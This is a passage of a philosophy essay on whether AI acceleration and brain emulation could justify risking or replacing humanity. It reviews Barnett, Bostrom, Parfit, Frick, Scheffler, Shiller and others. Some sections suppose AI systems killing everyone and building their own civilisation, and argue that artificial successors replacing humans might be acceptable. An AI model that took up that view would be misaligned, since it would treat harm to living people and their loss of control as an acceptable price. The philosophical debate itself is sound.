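Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, also gives priority to people alive today, but he doesn't rely on a person-affecting view. He responds to Bostrom's argument that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth more than saving billions of lives through faster progress, because extinction would prevent more than 10²³ future lives. Barnett accepts this for an asteroid that would leave the Earth lifeless. But if AI systems killed everyone, he argues, they would probably go on to build their own civilisation and might settle the universe. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would be a disaster for the 8 billion people now alive but not the loss of everything that could have come later.

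Barnett concludes that we should weigh the danger to living people against the benefits to them. He would delay AI by a year to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to reduce it by one point. A rough count of deaths supports both judgements. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay loses at most 62 million lives, or about 0.8% of the population. A delay therefore has to reduce the risk by around 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasts to save more lives than it loses. (Barnett says nearly a billion people would die in a decade, more than the 620 million expected at this rate.) He believes the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it, because technologies such as aircraft and anaesthesia became safer through use.

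If happy lives count equally whoever lives them, the universe might be no worse off with flourishing AI in our place. Every generation gives way to another, so replacement itself can't be the problem either. One could still object to the end of our species, but someone who objects to that for its own sake may simply favour her own kind. An impartial utilitarian could then put living people first in practice, since the long-run future would be about equally good whether humans or AI inherited it.

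But this conclusion may not hold if one future is even slightly better than the other, because the difference could outweigh everything at stake for the living, whose remaining years are a tiny fraction of all the years to come. A future of AI systems might be worse, for example, if they lack consciousness or pursue goals that produce little of value. Barnett thinks it is confused to deny them consciousness because they run on computers. He also argues that, to be justified on these grounds, a temporary delay would have to permanently improve the future, and that we can't predict effects over billions of years. He points out that nobody in other areas accepts definite harm now based on such predictions.

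Barnett's last point is his best, but it also limits what he can claim. If we know so little about AI's long-term effects, we can't assume that a civilisation of AI systems would be about as valuable as ours. Some people think that ignorance about something so large is a reason to keep our options open. Barnett rejects this too, because he knows of no historical case in which such caution clearly proved right.

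Barnett's argument is more convincing for emulations than for AI systems in general, since emulations start with human minds and human values. If scanning kills people, the reference case is a catastrophe in which emulations replace them, though there is little danger that the emulations will have alien goals. But his priorities would then count strongly against the reference case, because the people who died would receive none of the benefits.

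### Killing 97% for the sake of 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the probability of doom can more generally mean the expected fraction of the population that dies at the launch. Suppose a launch is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is then 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40, so the launch passes Bostrom's test. But it would kill nearly 7.8 billion people to benefit 240 million, and almost everyone would call that an atrocity.

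A launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone scores the same as one that is certain to kill 97% of people. For anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the 97% chance of killing everyone is worse, because the certain launch would leave 240 million survivors who could have children and rebuild. So if killing 97% of people is an atrocity, it is hard to see how a 97% chance of killing everyone could be acceptable.

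A defender of the model can answer that it measures life expectancy and was not meant to show that a risk is acceptable. The two launches also differ in ways that the average does not reflect. When everyone shares the same risk and the same fate, nobody gains from harm to others, whereas the first launch is sure to leave a few people with enormous benefits and the rest dead. Killing people deliberately may also be worse than allowing a risky technology to go ahead. A defender who gives these answers can keep the arithmetic, but must accept that fairness and the wrongness of killing also matter, so the 97% figure alone is of little help in deciding what to do.

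The model also leaves out a difference between the risks *p* and *q*. Suppose that in one case the launch is completely safe but uploading has an even chance of failing to preserve people (*q* = 0.5), and that in another uploading certainly preserves people but the launch has an even chance of killing everyone. Life expectancy is 700 years in both cases. In the first, the emulations continue human culture even if all 8 billion people have died, whereas in the second there is an even chance that no one is left to upload. A strict person-affecting view treats the two cases alike, although most of us would much prefer the first.

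### What existing people want

Even if only existing people count, they want more than long lives. They want their children to grow up, and many want the world to go on after they die. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for concentrating on people's well-being and largely neglecting their preferences. Bostrom does discuss preferences based on concern for others, but he thinks they roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake and they may prefer an earlier one for hers. Häggström replies that this covers only people alive today. Häggström himself also cares about future generations, and Bostrom's analysis leaves out that concern.

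A small change to the model can include such preferences. Suppose someone values the continuation of humanity as much as *h* extra years of her own life, and that humanity will continue unless the launch kills everyone. Launching is then better by her own standards if

(1 − *p*)(1,400 + *h*) > 40 + *h*.

If *h* is 40 years, so that humanity's future matters to her as much as the rest of her natural life, the highest tolerable risk falls only from 97% to 94%. For it to fall to 10%, *h* would have to be 12,200 years. The apparent support for Bostrom still depends on taking the 1,400 years at face value. Häggström expects ordinary people to be baffled by the suggestion that living to 1,000 could justify even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse. If he is right, many of them either value a thousand years of life far less than the model assumes or value humanity's survival far more than their own.

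With uploading, the effect of this concern depends on what someone means by "humanity". If she thinks the emulations would continue it, *h* cancels out of the choice about a safe launch, and she need only ask whether she would survive. If she thinks humanity is a biological species, uploading everyone ends it even if nobody dies, and she should agree only if 1,400*q* > 40 + *h*. For someone whose *h* is 400, this requires a *q* of more than 31%. A view that considers only existing people can therefore give weight to the survival of humanity if enough of them want it.

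Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks requiring everyone's consent may be asking too much, since it would rule out superintelligence altogether, but he considers the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum. Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out that a surgeon asks for the patient's consent first. Häggström also worries that Bostrom can disown reckless conclusions as mere results of one perspective while readers treat them as advice. This worry seems fair even though Bostrom states his limits openly, because the surgery comparison is much easier to remember than the limits.

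Consent is easier to obtain for uploading than for a launch. Nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone, but the clinics could ask each person separately whether to be uploaded. An old man who believes that his memories make him who he is could accept, while his animalist neighbour, who believes that he is a living organism, could refuse. Someone who puts existing people first has good reason to prefer voluntary uploading to scanning everyone, because a mistake about personal identity would kill only the people who had chosen to take the risk.

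## Moral views that value the continuation of humanity

On a strict person-affecting view, the end of humanity is bad only for the people who live through it or would have lived longer without it. Many philosophers think something else of value would also be lost, but they disagree about what it is, and therefore about whether emulations could preserve it.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the state that follows. Similarly, someone can dread a painful death without minding that she will one day not exist. On what Torres calls equivalence views, including Torres's own, human extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about. On these views, a plague that killed everyone would be terrible because of the suffering and early deaths, but nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely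 chose to have no children and the last people died comfortably in old age. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity would also be bad in itself. On pro-extinctionist views, that absence would be an improvement, though most people who hold these views condemn killing anyone to achieve it.

Whether the schoolteacher and the other 8 billion people survive uploading mainly affects the badness of going extinct, because it determines how many of them die early. The survival of humanity bears on the badness of being extinct, because humanity does not become extinct if the emulations continue it. The match is imperfect, since humanity can go extinct without any early deaths if everyone chooses to be childless. Also, on a further-loss view, being extinct may be bad because something other than humanity is missing, such as happy lives, which emulations could supply whether or not they were human.

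### Peace, a war that kills 99% and a war that kills everyone

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone would agree that each is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, because the first difference accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild, and civilisation has so far lasted for only a tiny fraction of the time it might last.

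Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, presented a version of this comparison to 1,251 people in Britain, with a catastrophe that kills 80% instead of Parfit's 99%. They randomly assigned participants to five groups. The control group read only the three outcomes. The second group read about zebras dying instead of people, and the third read about a catastrophe that left people unable to have children but killed nobody. The fourth read a short text asking them to consider the long-term consequences. The fifth read that humanity, if it survived, would go on for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression.

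Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and the 100% catastrophe last (83% of the control group) then said which difference was greater. Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction uniquely bad if they chose the difference between 80% and 100%. They repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and gave two of its five versions to 196 Oxford students.

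| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – |
| Prompt about the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Each percentage is the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. All the differences from the control group were statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the United States, which was just short of significance. A separate sample of people devoted to reducing existential risk consistently found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people think about the victims and neglect the long-term future unless somebody draws their attention to it.

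This seems right, but the control group's answers don't show that people think the end of humanity matters little. In a population of 8 billion, the 80% catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people, and the 100% catastrophe kills another 1.6 billion. Someone who thought the end of humanity was as bad as 4 billion deaths would still judge the first difference greater, since 6.4 is more than 1.6 + 4. To judge the second greater, she would have to think the end of humanity was worse than 4.8 billion deaths, or 7.84 billion in Parfit's original version.

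None of the versions mentions emulation. In the last one, participants read that if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Knowledge and culture both survive in the reference case, so the experiments don't show whether people would think emulations made up for any of the loss. The sterilisation version comes closest to separating the two kinds of survival, because everyone alive survives the catastrophe but humanity will die out. Even then, more than half of the British participants and about seven in ten Americans chose the first difference, perhaps because they saw being unable to have children as a serious harm to each person.

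Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans and Chinese people whether extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. In each sample, 66% to 70% said it would, and 6% to 9% said it would be good. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. These reasons concern being extinct as well as going extinct. But when Americans ranked eight social goals, they put reducing the risk of extinction sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

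### Good lives, whoever lives them

The total view, which total utilitarians hold, supports Parfit's verdict most directly. It ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. The main argument for it is that a good year of life is worth the same whoever lives it and whenever. Since future people could vastly outnumber us, preventing their existence would be a far greater loss than our deaths. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw that preventing it would be a great loss even if nobody died early. He thought there was nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime conceivable.

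On the total view, the continuation of humanity matters only as a means to happy lives. A future of conscious, happy emulations would therefore fully satisfy this view, even if every existing person had died. Suppose the scan kills the schoolteacher, and her emulation then has the 40 good years she would have had. Other things equal, total happiness is unchanged. If the emulation has 50 such years, the outcome is better on the total view than if she had never been scanned.

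Many people will feel that this gets something wrong about the schoolteacher. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues for a view of this kind but grants that it seems to treat people as mere "containers" of well-being. A defender can reply that the total view only ranks outcomes, so someone can accept the ranking and still hold that the clinic violated the schoolteacher's rights by killing her. That would explain why the clinic acted wrongly, but it would not satisfy her husband, who thinks the world has also lost something.

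If good lives are what matter, it might even be right to replace ourselves on purpose. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) argues that once we can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than we do and use resources more efficiently, we should let our species die out to make room for them. Shiller assumes that we will be able to give these creatures any morally relevant trait, including consciousness, and leave out our vices.

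Shiller starts from a principle that most people accept, rather than from the total view. The principle is that we shouldn't take a small benefit for ourselves if it leaves future generations much worse off, even if our choice changes who those generations are. For example, we shouldn't profit from heating the planet on the grounds that the victims would otherwise never have been born. Shiller then argues that we should also make a small sacrifice if it leaves future generations much better off. It is hard to reject this step by saying that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them, because our choice also determines who will exist. In both cases we choose between a better-off population and a worse-off one, and it is hard to see why choosing the worse-off one would be a harm in one case and only a failure to benefit in the other. And if only harms counted, we might have to reject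 almost every policy with large long-term effects, since nearly all of them do some harm.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. He imagines each generation being smaller than the last, with the final humans enjoying the company of one another and of their artificial offspring. So his argument doesn't support scanning that kills everyone, because death would seriously harm the people scanned. If the scanning had already happened, the emulations would only partly satisfy him. They don't age or need farmland, but they inherit our tempers and prejudices along with our brains' wiring. The emulated schoolteacher is still impatient with slow pupils, which a designed teacher needn't be. By Shiller's reasoning, the emulations should in turn consider letting something better replace them.

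One objection Shiller discusses is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do, and are worth preserving for that reason even if other creatures would live better. He replies that engineers could create far more varied minds than ours, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species. This answers the objection, but someone attached to humanity doesn't value it for the diversity it adds. Shiller compares such attachment to bias in favour of one's own race or sex, a comparison that Williams rejected.

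### Humanity as something worth keeping

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) offers an alternative to maximising the number of happy lives. He argues that humanity has final value, as great works of art, natural wonders and cultures do. Anyone who appreciates such a thing will be disposed to protect and preserve it. According to Mogensen, Frick thinks this value comes from humanity's special capacities. His view explains why many people want humanity to continue but don't want as many people as the planet can support. Someone who loves tigers likewise wants there to be tigers in a thousand years without wanting as many as possible.

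Frick wants humanity itself to continue, and his argument doesn't require any particular person to be part of it. Finneron-Burns observes that people often treat humanity almost as a corporate entity, independent of the individuals who make it up. So if the emulations are humanity, its final value survives the deaths of all 8 billion people. Frick does not say exactly what the survival of humanity requires. The emulations have the capacities that he thinks make humanity valuable, and unlike his disconnected generations, they know who came before them. But a perfect copy of a painting lacks much of the original's value, and someone might think the same of emulated humanity. This comparison works best if emulations are not our descendants. If they are, they are more like the next generation of players in an old orchestra.

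A more technical objection concerns what Frick calls the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher John Broome argues that this neutrality is "greedy". Adding a person with a good life and adding one with an even better life can't both be exactly as good as adding nobody, because the second is better than the first. So "neither better nor worse" must be a looser relation than "exactly as good", and this looseness lets neutrality absorb other values. For example, adding a happy person while giving someone else a small benefit might still be neither better nor worse than doing nothing. Mogensen points out that if humanity continues, it will add billions of people. The neutrality of adding them could absorb humanity's final value too, and then we could no longer say that survival was better than extinction.

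Frick can reply that his claim concerns how to respond to something valuable, not how to rank whole outcomes. A man can have good reason to look after his grandfather's violin even if nobody can say whether a world with it is better, all things considered, than a world without it. Mogensen himself treats the relation between conserving valuable things and ranking outcomes as an open question.

G. A. Cohen defended a more general conservatism. As Mogensen presents it, we should be biased towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something better. If a museum replaced a fresco by Fra Angelico with a slightly finer new painting, it would have more beauty on its walls, but it would have valued the fresco only for the beauty it contained. Cohen thought we should value such things for themselves. He distinguished this from valuing something because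 of its connection to us, as a child values her own toy rabbit.

Cohen's view, unlike the total view and Frick's, gives weight to both kinds of survival. A person is a particular valuable thing as clearly as a fresco is, so if scanning kills the schoolteacher, an emulation of equal or greater value does not make up for the loss. The same is true of the other 8 billion people. But humanity may also be a particular valuable thing, like a single old tree, and it survives if scanning counts as descent. A conservative could then say that the clinics had preserved one thing of great value while destroying 8 billion others.

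Mogensen doubts that humanity is a suitable object of this attitude. Cohen applies it only to things that are valuable on the whole, which excludes unjust institutions, and humanity's record is mixed at best. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Over the past 500 years, human activity has also driven mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians extinct at rates at least as high as those of the five great mass extinctions. Someone who wants to conserve species and ecosystems might therefore count humanity among the main threats to them. But this seems to be a reason to change what humanity does rather than to stop caring whether it survives. An institution that did serious wrong in the past can still be worth keeping if its present members behave well.

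### People who come after us, and people who came before

Scheffler argues that we depend on people who don't yet exist more than we realise. In his doomsday scenario, you will live to an ordinary old age, but you know that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. In his infertility scenario, which he takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early, but no one has any more children. He expects that people in either situation would lose heart in much of what they do. A scientist might see little point in research that could lead to a cure in fifty years. In the infertility scenario, she can't be grieving for people whose lives will be cut short, since nobody dies early. Nor can her reaction be explained by the fact that everyone now alive will die, since we already know this and most of us get on with our work regardless.

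He claims that the survival of humanity matters more to us than our own survival. He means only that the imminent end of humanity would do more than the prospect of our own deaths to undermine our ability to see other things as mattering. In Boston Review, he grants that many people are terrified of death.

Scheffler wants "the chain of human generations", a phrase Fanciullo quotes from his later work, to continue under conditions in which people can flourish. Artificial successors might be an adequate substitute. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating them could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. If he is right, emulations could provide what Scheffler thinks we need for some projects, but not for all. A mathematician could expect emulated mathematicians to build on her work. But if emulations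 were to replace all biological humans within ten years, a researcher studying childhood leukaemia would know that soon no one would have the disease he was trying to treat.

Successors can make people's lives more meaningful by giving them something to look forward to, but only while those people are alive. Once the clinics have scanned the last person, the emulations can no longer do this for the dead, though they will need successors of their own. On this part of Scheffler's argument, it therefore matters most whether people waiting for the clinics believe that the emulations will carry on what they care about. Scheffler also holds that the value of humanity gives us reasons to continue the chain that don't depend on our attachments. These reasons would still apply if everyone had died.

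One objection to Scheffler's argument is that our projects may not depend on posterity, since we keep working even though humanity will end some day whatever we do. His defenders can reply that most projects need some future, but not an endless one. A cure for leukaemia is worth finding if doctors can use it for a few centuries. This seems a good answer, but it means the argument gives living people a strong reason to want humanity to survive the next few centuries and a much weaker reason to want it to survive the next billion years.

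As Fanciullo reports, Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argued in 2020 that if we let humanity end, we would wrong people in the past who made grave sacrifices for future generations and for the long-term future of the species. Those sacrifices are worthwhile only if the future generations exist and have lives worth living.

Whether emulations would be enough to meet our obligation to the dead depends on what the dead were trying to do. A woman who spent her life campaigning for public libraries so that later generations could read would surely be content with emulated readers. A man who gave his life so that his family line would continue might not be, unless scanning counts as descent. The obligation can also remain after the 8 billion people alive today are gone, because the emulations could inherit it. If scanning killed people who went willingly for the sake of the future, the emulations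 would have a new obligation to them.

One reason to doubt the argument is that most of these sacrifices have already achieved their purpose. Parents who went hungry in 1847 so that their children could eat got what they wanted when the children grew up, and it is hard to believe that humanity's end in the year 3000 would wrong them. Kaczmarek and Beard can answer that some people had the whole future in mind, and that helping the first few generations only partly fulfils a sacrifice made for all of them. But then the obligation is to a fairly small group of people in the past, and it can't be that everyone who makes such a sacrifice gains the power to bind others forever. Fanciullo also finds Finneron-Burns's critique of the argument convincing.

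### How much misery humanity could outweigh

Fanciullo objects to Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard together. They all think the continuation of humanity has some value beyond the welfare of future people, and he asks how much. He assumes that humanity would go extinct because people stopped having children, so that no early deaths complicate the comparison. If everyone born from then on would be miserable, extinction would plainly be better. He expects them to say it would also be better if every future life were just barely not worth living. If every life were just barely worth living, survival would be better.

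Suppose we start with the slightly good lives and make them slightly bad one at a time. At some point, survival stops being better than extinction. If this happens as soon as the bad lives outnumber the good ones, the extra value of humanity is so small that a tiny change in one person's life can outweigh it. If it happens later, there must be a particular number of bad lives that humanity's value can't outweigh, and any number we choose seems arbitrary.

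Fanciullo considers the reply that survival and extinction might be only imprecisely equal in the middle of the range. For example, neither Bach nor Einstein was the greater genius, yet one more great paper by Einstein would not have made him greater than Bach. But we would still have to say where survival stops being imprecisely equal to extinction and becomes worse. Fanciullo concludes that we should count only the welfare of future lives.

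Fanciullo's objection proves less than he thinks. We often have to weigh different kinds of things without being able to say exactly when one outweighs the other. A patient may be right to accept a week of pain to save her hand but refuse fifty years of it, even if nobody can say how many days would be too many. Fanciullo's preferred view avoids this problem only by counting a single kind of value. Still, his objection shows that these views need at least a rough estimate of how much humanity is worth.

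Whether emulations count as humanity could matter a great deal. Suppose their civilisation settles permanently into a state where half the lives are slightly good and half are equally bad. If only welfare counts, this is exactly as good as having no one there. On Frick's view, it could be better, but only if the emulations count as humanity.

### Whether the date matters

Humanity will end at some point, and Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that, from an impersonal perspective, it doesn't matter when. Most of these views assume that it does matter. It may be good that there have been people at all, but it doesn't follow that more centuries of them would be better, just as three more acts wouldn't improve a play that is already complete. Lenman is also sceptical of grand visions of human history as a story with an ending to reach.

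Lenman does think we have personal reasons to want successors. People want someone to think about them and their work after they die, and many have children partly to leave behind something they value. These reasons can be part of a good life, but they are overridden if the successors would suffer badly. If Lenman is right, the end of humanity would not be an impersonal loss even in the reference case, whatever we decide about the emulations. The wish to be thought about after death might be fulfilled there in an odd way. The schoolteacher's emulation knows as much about her life and work as anyone could, but it wouldn't think of her as a predecessor, because it believes it is her.

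A total utilitarian will object that a later end is better because it allows more good lives. Lenman can reply that this assumes that adding good lives makes the world better in itself, which he disputes. Anyone drawn to the intuition of neutrality should have some sympathy with him. His view is harder to accept when an early end cuts off something unfinished, such as a theory of physics one generation from completion. But he could say that the disappointment would be the physicists' own, since they have a personal reason to want the work finished.

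The philosopher Toby Handfield reaches a similar conclusion about our species for different reasons. He argues that the main reasons to delay the end of *Homo sapiens* are partial, meaning that they come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may also be impartial reasons, but he expects these to eventually favour ending the species sooner. Our descendants could then face a tragic conflict between loyalty to their own and an impartial duty to end the species. Uploading might lessen this conflict. In the reference case, the last generation of *Homo sapiens* is the 8 billion people who go to the clinics. By the time the last of them arrives, most of what they are attached to, including their children, friends and unfinished work, is on the computers.
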